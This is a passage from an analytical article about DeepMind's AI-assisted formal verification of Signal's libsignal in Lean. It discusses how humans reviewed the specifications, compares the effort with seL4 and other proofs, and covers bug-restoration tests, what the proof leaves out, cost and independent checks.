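The difference affects how carefully people could have read. If an expert can properly check 100 lines of dense definitions an hour, five experts splitting 26,000 lines would need 52 hours each, which is feasible in a four-week project. For 65,000 lines, they would need 130 hours each, more than three full working weeks, which would leave little time for other work. In that case, they either read much faster, had help from other people, or did some of the reading outside the four weeks.

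The post calls the one percent "a massive time savings", but it's unclear what DeepMind is comparing it with, since the kernel would check the rest of the proof even if people had written it.

The audit could also have missed something. If an agent overlooks a bad step in a proof, no harm is done, because the kernel would reject the step. But if it overlooks a definition that changes the meaning of a theorem, people might never look at that definition. An ordinary program can find the definitions without an AI model's judgement. It can start from the final theorems and list every definition used in their statements, then every definition those use, and so on. DeepMind must have had some way to identify the trusted lines, since it counted them.

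### Five people, nine authors and four weeks

Antipov's five specialists directed the agents. The paper has nine authors, which is consistent with this because research papers usually also credit people who designed the system, advised on the subject or supervised the work. One author, Jonathan Katz, is a cryptographer who co-wrote a standard textbook in the field. The press accounts don't identify the five specialists, so we can't tell which authors spent the four weeks directing agents.

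It's also unclear what the four weeks include. WIRED, as quoted by Schneier, writes that DeepMind conducted the project in four weeks, and *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* applies the figure to "the whole project". The specifications were part of the project, so the period should include drafting and reviewing them. It probably doesn't include building AlphaProof Code. The AArch64 semantics could have been part of the project or of building AlphaProof Code, since DeepMind would need them to verify any program for that processor family.

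The same article reports that DeepMind partly built on earlier verification of Signal that other people had done without AI. Researchers had spent years working out how to state Signal's security properties precisely, and the four weeks don't include that time.

The project took 20 person-weeks, or less than five months of one person's time, if only the five specialists worked full-time, and 36 person-weeks if all nine authors did. Neither number includes preparation, and both would be lower if people worked part-time.

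### How the effort compares with other proofs

Before AI agents, the best-known project of this kind was the verification of seL4, a small operating-system core. It took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). That is about 50 times the 20 person-weeks above, but the ratio is a poor measure of how much AI helped because the two projects differ in other ways.

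Some of the differences exaggerate how much work seL4 took by comparison. By its developers' account, roughly nine of the 20 years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and DeepMind's figure probably leaves out the equivalent work. The original seL4 proof also established functional correctness, meaning that the code does everything its specification requires and nothing else, whereas DeepMind proved only selected security properties. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that seL4 now has proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality on 64-bit ARM processors.

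The comparison with seL4 also understates the difficulty of the Signal work in other ways. The seL4 team designed the kernel with verification in mind and could change its code when a proof exposed a problem, while DeepMind's team had to verify libsignal as Signal had written it. The original seL4 proof also covered C source code, whereas DeepMind's covers machine instructions.

Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed even less human time. Martin reports that one researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days (the team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the result). The proof is twice as long as the Signal proof, but people had much less to review. Here is the whole statement:

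```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat) (hn : 3 ≤ n) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

Anyone who knows the notation can compare this with the textbook theorem in a few minutes. The agents also had a published proof to follow. For Signal, people had to judge 26,000 lines, and no textbook contains a proof that the instructions in libsignal's binary keep messages secret.

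Lean's June 2026 slides describe how Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, worked with Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for smart contracts. A borrow checker enforces rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of data. The 39,000 lines took 27 working days, about four or five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

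*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents took six weeks to move CompCert into Lean. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The agents could work from its specifications and its original proof, which was already finished in Rocq.

| Project | Reported effort | What people and agents started with | What they proved |
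|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, original proof | 20 person-years | A kernel designed for verification | The C code meets its full specification |
| Move borrow checker | 27 working days, with Claude | An existing borrow checker | Properties of the checker's rules |
| CompCert4Lean | Six weeks, with parallel agents | A finished proof in Rocq | The compiler preserves the meaning of programs |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One researcher and dozens of agents, 11 days | A published proof | One statement about whole numbers |
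| Signal | Five people and a team of agents, four weeks | Signal's code and earlier analyses of its design | Selected security properties of one binary |

CompCert4Lean took longer than the Signal proof even though its agents had a finished proof to copy. Calendar time is a poor measure of difficulty because it depends on how many agents run at once and how much computing they use.

The amount of human work also depends on whether people want to find bugs or establish that code is correct. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus, who work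 at the verification company Runtime Verification, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they argue that a run driven entirely by a language model doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. An incomplete specification can still expose real bugs, but a claim of correctness depends on the whole specification. DeepMind claimed correctness, so its experts had to review every specification.

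### Whether people can judge the part they have to read

Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, asked who would read six million lines and who would "be able to take it all in". Nobody has to do either for the proofs, because the kernel checks every step. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* makes the same point about its own 1.6 million lines of Rocq, most of which are proofs. Their contents are largely irrelevant as long as Rocq validates them and they establish the intended final theorem.

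The researchers extend this argument to most of their specifications. Intermediate specifications describe parts of the program, and agents use them to prove the final theorem. If one is too weak, either the agents can't prove the final theorem with it or its weakness doesn't matter. The researchers can therefore audit them less carefully and concentrate on the final theorem, which they made much simpler. The same applies to lemmas about individual functions in the Signal proof. But the final theorems about Signal can't be nearly as short as Fermat's Last Theorem, because they need definitions of the attacker, the protocol's goals and the processor.

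Robinson also worried about how language models handle things that weren't in their training data. This is mainly a risk in the specifications, where a model might replace an unusual feature of Signal's design with a more common one from another protocol and still produce valid Lean.

Robinson's question about taking it all in is therefore a serious objection to relying on the 26,000 trusted lines. They are short enough to read, but a reader can understand each line and still miss a mistake. Suppose we want to state that a conversation recovers after a theft. We number the messages and write `safe m` to mean that message m is secret:

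```lean
def Recovers (safe : Nat → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ theft : Nat, ∃ later : Nat, safe later

theorem too_weak : Recovers (fun m => m = 0) := by
  intro theft
  exact ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

The definition looks reasonable. For every time of theft, there is a later message that is safe. But `later` is only a name, and nothing in the definition requires that message to come after the theft. The theorem shows the consequence. A messenger that protects only message 0 and exposes every other message still counts as one that recovers. To fix the definition, we have to add the missing condition:

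```lean
def RecoversAfter (safe : Nat → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ theft : Nat, ∃ later : Nat, theft < later ∧ safe later
```

Names like `later` make specifications easier to read, but they also encourage readers to assume the definitions match what they expect. AI drafting may make this worse, because models choose fluent names and write tidy comments even when the definition is wrong. Reviewers who approve a draft may also check only what is there, without thinking about what the definition should contain, as they would have to if they wrote it themselves.

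Human review in this field has had mixed results. Reviewers of the quantum cryptography project caught a protocol in which neither participant could have computed the key. But DeepMind's team found 15 gaps and errors in the earlier analysis of the Double Ratchet, which specialists had written and which was already available for others to read.

Outside readers may also be slow to check Signal's specifications. On 10 October 2026, four days after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Those problems were well known, and mathematicians were paying close attention. Signal's specifications are longer, and fewer people can read them because they require some knowledge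 of cryptography, Lean and machine code.

Tests can help with the security definitions as well as with the description of ARM instructions. A reviewer can write a bad program and try to prove that it meets the specification, as in `too_weak` above. DeepMind did something similar when it restored two old bugs to Signal's code. If a bad program meets the specification, the specification is too weak. Even if every bad program the reviewer thinks of fails to meet it, a worse one may still do so.

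There is also a way to estimate how many mistakes reviewers have missed. Two people read the same specifications without talking to each other, and then compare their lists. If the first found a mistakes, the second found b, and c mistakes are on both lists, the estimated total is

total ≈ a × b / c

The second reader found c of the a mistakes that the first reader found, so the second reader probably found about the same share of all the mistakes. If the readers found 20 and 15 mistakes, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together they found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different mistakes, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that each reader's chance of finding a mistake doesn't depend on whether the other found it, and subtle mistakes are hard for both readers to see.

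A team of experts can make 26,000 lines much more reliable than a first draft, especially if several people read each definition and look for cases where it fails. A single careful reading would be weaker evidence of reliability. DeepMind says experts reviewed every specification, but not how many people read each one or how many mistakes they found, so it's unclear which kind of review took place.

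## What the proof covers and how the framework was tested

DeepMind tested its specifications against two real bugs that Signal had fixed long ago. The team put the bugs back into isolated test builds, and the agents produced machine-checked proofs that the resulting programs were insecure.

### The two restored bugs

Antipov describes both bugs in general terms. One made the program save an unsafe session state. The session state is the record of keys and counters that a phone keeps for a conversation and updates as messages arrive. Saving a bad record can do lasting damage because the phone computes later keys from it.

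The other bug broke a check on a public key when two people reconnected. A program that skips such a check may accept a key it should refuse, possibly one an attacker chose.

EconoTimes reports that each bug violated a symbolic theorem, which assumes that the cryptography is perfect. This makes sense because both bugs were mistakes in the program's logic that an attacker could exploit without breaking a cipher. Neither article names the theorems. A missing key check would most likely violate authentication, while a bad session state could violate any of several properties, depending on what was wrong with it.

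WIRED describes the test differently in the passage that Schneier quotes, saying that the researchers ran AlphaProof Code on "older versions of Signal" and showed that the protocol "could not be formally verified". The other accounts are more specific and describe a stronger test. An old version differs from the current one in many ways, any of which could cause a proof to fail, but restoring a bug to a test build changes very little else. It is also harder to show that a program is insecure than to fail to show that it's secure.

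### Proving a violation

A failed proof attempt doesn't show that a program is insecure. The agents may have missed a proof, or the specification may require something that no messaging app could provide.

To prove a violation, the agents have to show that an attack exists, and the kernel checks every step. Here is a toy version of a broken key check, which has nothing to do with Signal's actual code:

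```lean
def accepts (saved offered : Nat) : Bool := true

theorem accepts_impostor :
    ∃ saved offered : Nat, saved ≠ offered ∧ accepts saved offered = true :=
  ⟨1, 2, by decide, rfl⟩
```

The function should return `true` only if the offered key matches the saved one, but the programmer forgot to compare them. The theorem is that the function accepts some key that doesn't match, and the proof gives an example in which the saved key is 1 and the offered key is 2. For a program like libsignal, the example would be a series of messages and attacker actions that ends with something the specification forbids. The agents would also have to prove that the machine instructions allow that series.

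A proven violation also shows that the theorem isn't empty, because a violation needs a case where the theorem's condition is true and the program is still insecure. Nobody could prove a violation of the earlier example `always_secure`, which states that the program is secure if 1 equals 2. The conditions in the theorems that DeepMind's agents disproved can therefore be met, at least in the buggy builds.

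### What two known bugs can show

Two bugs are too few to estimate how often AlphaProof Code would find flaws in other software. A method that catches half of all bugs would still catch both a quarter of the time. DeepMind also chose bugs that people already understood. libsignal's code is public, so the fixes may have been in Gemini's training data. The press accounts don't mention whether anyone told the agents where to look.

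The detection rate matters less for the verified binary, because the finished proof rules out every bug that would violate one of its theorems, including bugs nobody has thought of. The remaining danger is a bug that harms users without violating any theorem. The test with old bugs is useful mainly as evidence about this danger. Both bugs were real flaws, and the specifications were strong enough to exclude them.

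That evidence covers only part of the specifications. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* counts ten theorems, and the two bugs each violated one, so they tested at most two of the ten. EconoTimes mentions no violation of a computational theorem. DeepMind could get much better evidence by making hundreds of small, harmful changes to the code and counting how many of the altered programs the agents can prove insecure. Programmers call this mutation testing and use it to judge their ordinary tests. Every altered program that still met the specifications would need an explanation, and in some cases the explanation would be a gap in the specifications.

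The agents found no new vulnerability in the code they examined. This follows from the proof, since they couldn't have proved a theorem that libsignal violated. The finding isn't evidence about the rest of the code.

### What the proof leaves out

DeepMind's exclusions leave several kinds of attack open.

**Key generation.** The theorems don't establish that a phone picks its keys unpredictably. The Debian failure described earlier shows the danger of predictable long-term keys. Randomness also matters after a theft, because the conversation doesn't become secure again if the thief can predict the fresh secret that the two phones mix in.

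**Group messaging.** In a Signal group, each member's phone creates a key for its own group messages and sends it to the other members through one-to-one sessions. The proof is relevant to that delivery, but not to what happens afterwards. The phones update each group key with a one-way function and add no fresh secrets, so someone who steals a key can decrypt the sender's later messages until the sender's phone replaces it. Group chats also need rules about who may join and when a removed member loses access. DeepMind has left both the key updates and the membership rules for future work.

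Many people use Signal on both a phone and a laptop, and each device has its own keys and sessions. An attacker who tricks someone into linking an extra device receives messages as a legitimate recipient, and can read them all even if the encryption works correctly. Antipov mentions a documented case of someone linking an outside device to a protected chat without breaking the cryptography.

**Side channels.** These are leaks through things like timing or power use. Suppose a program checks a secret 16-byte code one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can measure the delay learns how many bytes were right and can guess them one by one. That takes at most

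16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts

instead of up to 256¹⁶, a number with 39 digits. Cryptographic libraries normally compare all the bytes every time to prevent this. But a theorem that ignores timing holds for both versions of the program.

**The phone apps.** The Android and iOS apps decide when to call libsignal, where to store messages and what to show in notifications. Ganglani adds that DeepMind didn't check for crashes or memory leaks. Spyware on a phone can read messages before the app encrypts them, and no proof about libsignal can prevent that. JG6, a commenter on Schneier's post, called encryption without a secure device "worse than nothing". That is an exaggeration, because encryption still protects messages from anyone who can only watch the network.

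The phone apps also contain different binaries from the Linux one that DeepMind verified, so the theorems don't automatically apply to them.

The proof also leaves a gap in authentication, because the theorem assumes that each phone starts with the right identity key. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* describes how Signal addresses this separately, with a tamper-evident log that records which public key belongs to which phone number or username. Independent auditors sign the entries, and the app regularly checks its own user's entry. To check a contact, the user still has to tap a button on the safety-number screen.

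### WhatsApp and the apps people run

WhatsApp has its own modified version of libsignal, which DeepMind didn't examine. The technology site 9to5Mac was therefore wrong about WhatsApp in its headline, "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure."

*From Specs to Apps* (Said, Morio and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the apps people run follow the protocol, which DeepMind's proof leaves open. It also covers WhatsApp's version of the protocol. The researchers used SpecMon, a program that monitors another program while it runs. They modified Signal Desktop to report its cryptographic operations and network messages, and collected the same information from WhatsApp Web through the browser's developer tools. SpecMon compares each reported event with a formal model of the protocol and raises an alarm if no rule in the model allows it. The researchers used a second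 tool, Tamarin, to prove security properties of a closely related version of the model.

In the runs the researchers observed, both apps behaved as the models allowed. For both models, Tamarin proved authentication and the secrecy of the first shared key under stated assumptions about the attacker. The monitoring also revealed undocumented differences between WhatsApp's ratchet code and Signal's. A theorem about one version therefore may not hold for the other, although the differences aren't necessarily vulnerabilities.

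| | DeepMind | Said and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A small test program with libsignal 0.105.4 | Signal Desktop with libsignal 0.88.1, and WhatsApp Web |
| Runs covered | Every run the theorems allow for | The runs the researchers observed |
| Link between code and security | A proof about machine instructions | Monitoring against a formal model |
| Reported effort | Four weeks | Three person-weeks for the WhatsApp part |

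The two methods miss different kinds of errors. SpecMon can't detect errors in parts of an app that nobody uses during the test. It also doesn't check how an app stores its data, so it might miss a bug like the one that saved an unsafe session state, at least until the app used that state. And it depends on the company's honesty, because a company could hide a back door outside the events SpecMon monitors. But it works on full-sized apps, including ones whose source code is secret.

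The models that Said and colleagues built also show a limit on recovery after a theft. Two devices can have several sessions with each other, and the software sometimes starts a new one, for example after a decryption error. The ratchet repairs only its own session, and both models contain a known counterexample in which the conversation as a whole doesn't recover. This doesn't contradict DeepMind's theorem if the theorem is about a single session, and Antipov writes that secrecy returns only under certain conditions. But someone whose phone was briefly taken would care whether the whole conversation recovers.

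### The cryptographic building blocks

DeepMind's proofs assume that the underlying cryptographic algorithms are sound, but "sound" has several definitions. Cryspen's *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, which examined the handshake's design, found a case where the usual definition isn't enough.

The post-quantum part of the handshake uses a key encapsulation mechanism (KEM). Alice's phone takes one of Bob's public keys and produces a secret, together with a locked copy that only Bob's matching private key can open. If an attacker has stolen one of Bob's private keys and gets Alice's phone to use the matching public key, the attacker can open the locked copy, lock the same secret again with a different public key of Bob's, and send it on. Bob's phone opens it normally, and the attacker then has the same secret as both phones.

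With some KEMs, one stolen key would therefore compromise all of Bob's other post-quantum keys, even ones his phone creates later. These KEMs can still satisfy the standard definition of a secure KEM, which doesn't rule out locking the same secret again. Cryspen verified that the attack is impossible with Kyber, the KEM that Signal uses, and Signal revised the protocol's specification in response to the analysis. Reviewers of DeepMind's specifications have to check for this kind of detail, because the theorems must assume enough about the KEM for the agents to prove them, but the proof doesn't apply to Signal if they assume more than Kyber provides.

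An assumption can also turn out to be false years after people accepted it. In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo published SIDH, a key exchange meant to resist quantum computers. SIKE, a KEM based on it, was still a candidate for US standardisation in 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it with an ordinary computer. Signal's handshake uses Kyber, which relies on different mathematics, so their attack doesn't affect it. But rerunning a proof like DeepMind's wouldn't reveal this kind of weakness, because the proof assumes the algorithms are sound.

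### Outside assessments

Ehren Kret, Signal's technology chief, praised the work. He knows the code well but stands to benefit from good news about it.

Schneier, a well-known security expert, wrote only that "this seems like a good thing" before quoting WIRED and DeepMind. His comment is a favourable first impression from someone with no stake in the result, but not a technical review. Ganglani, who writes a personal technology blog, says the achievement is real but objects to how people describe it, especially the idea that Signal now has "zero bugs". EconoTimes and *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* quote nobody from outside Google and Signal.

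The public praise is mostly for the idea of the project. A review by a cryptographer who had read the specifications would be more useful. It could confirm, for example, that the attacker in the forward-secrecy theorem can steal everything a real attacker could.

### Cost and scale

In their abstract, Chaudhuri and colleagues write that AI can make formal verification "practical for real-world systems". Chaudhuri was more cautious in public, saying there was "a long distance to go" before the method could scale to all the world's software.

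Google calls the method computationally demanding but hasn't published the cost. The finished proof is roughly 65 million tokens long, so writing it out once at Carbon's launch price of $10 per million output tokens would cost a customer about $650. The real figure must be far higher, because the agents also had to read files, reason about the problem and make failed attempts. If they wrote 100 tokens for every one they kept, the output alone would cost $65,000. That ratio is a guess, and the estimate excludes the cost of the text the agents read and the computers that ran Lean.

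*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* gives a cost estimate for a related task. Its agents proved that cryptographic algorithms written in Rust were correct, at an average of a few dollars per line, though the cost varied greatly with the algorithm and the model. At $3 a line, verifying a 10,000-line component would cost $30,000. Many companies could afford that for their most sensitive code, but few would pay it for everything they write. The Signal work differed from this task because it covered machine code and the security of a whole protocol.

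Size is another obstacle. The Signal proof has about 46 lines for each machine instruction. A program with 50 megabytes of machine code has 12.5 million instructions, so at the same rate its proof would be 575 million lines long. Reusing lemmas might shorten the proof greatly, but a larger program also has more parts that can affect one another, which could lengthen it. Somebody would also have to specify what all that code should do, and most software has no written specification as precise as Signal's security goals.

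Signal also updates libsignal often. The April 2026 version of Signal Desktop that Said and colleagues tested used libsignal 0.88.1. By November DeepMind had verified 0.105.4, 17 versions later in Signal's numbering. If Signal continues at that pace, a proof about one version will be out of date within weeks. Most updates change only a small part of the code, so agents could probably reuse most of the proof, but even a small change can move code and data to new addresses throughout the binary. The cost of repairing the proof after each update may therefore matter more to Signal than the cost of producing it once. DeepMind hasn't reported repairing the proof after an update.

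### Independent checks

Antipov, EconoTimes and Schneier don't mention anyone outside DeepMind who has rebuilt the binary, rerun the whole proof or audited the specifications. Their articles appeared within a week of the release, which is very little time for work of this size.

Rerunning the proof would be easier than auditing the specifications, since it mostly takes a large computer. It would confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions, which few people doubt. An audit would take experts much longer but would be far more informative. Outsiders could also restore other old Signal bugs and try to prove that each one violates a theorem. A serious bug that violated none would mean the specifications have a gap.

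Signal Shot, the public project to verify Signal in Lean, could provide another check. According to Lean's slides, Rolfe Schmidt represents Signal in the project and Max Tegmark represents the Beneficial AI Foundation. If the participants define forward secrecy and the other properties independently of DeepMind, the two groups can compare their definitions. Both sets would be in Lean, so once somebody had connected the two descriptions of the program, agents could try to prove that the two definitions of each property imply each other. If one of these proofs were impossible, the two groups would have understood the property differently, and people would have to decide which version Signal's users need.
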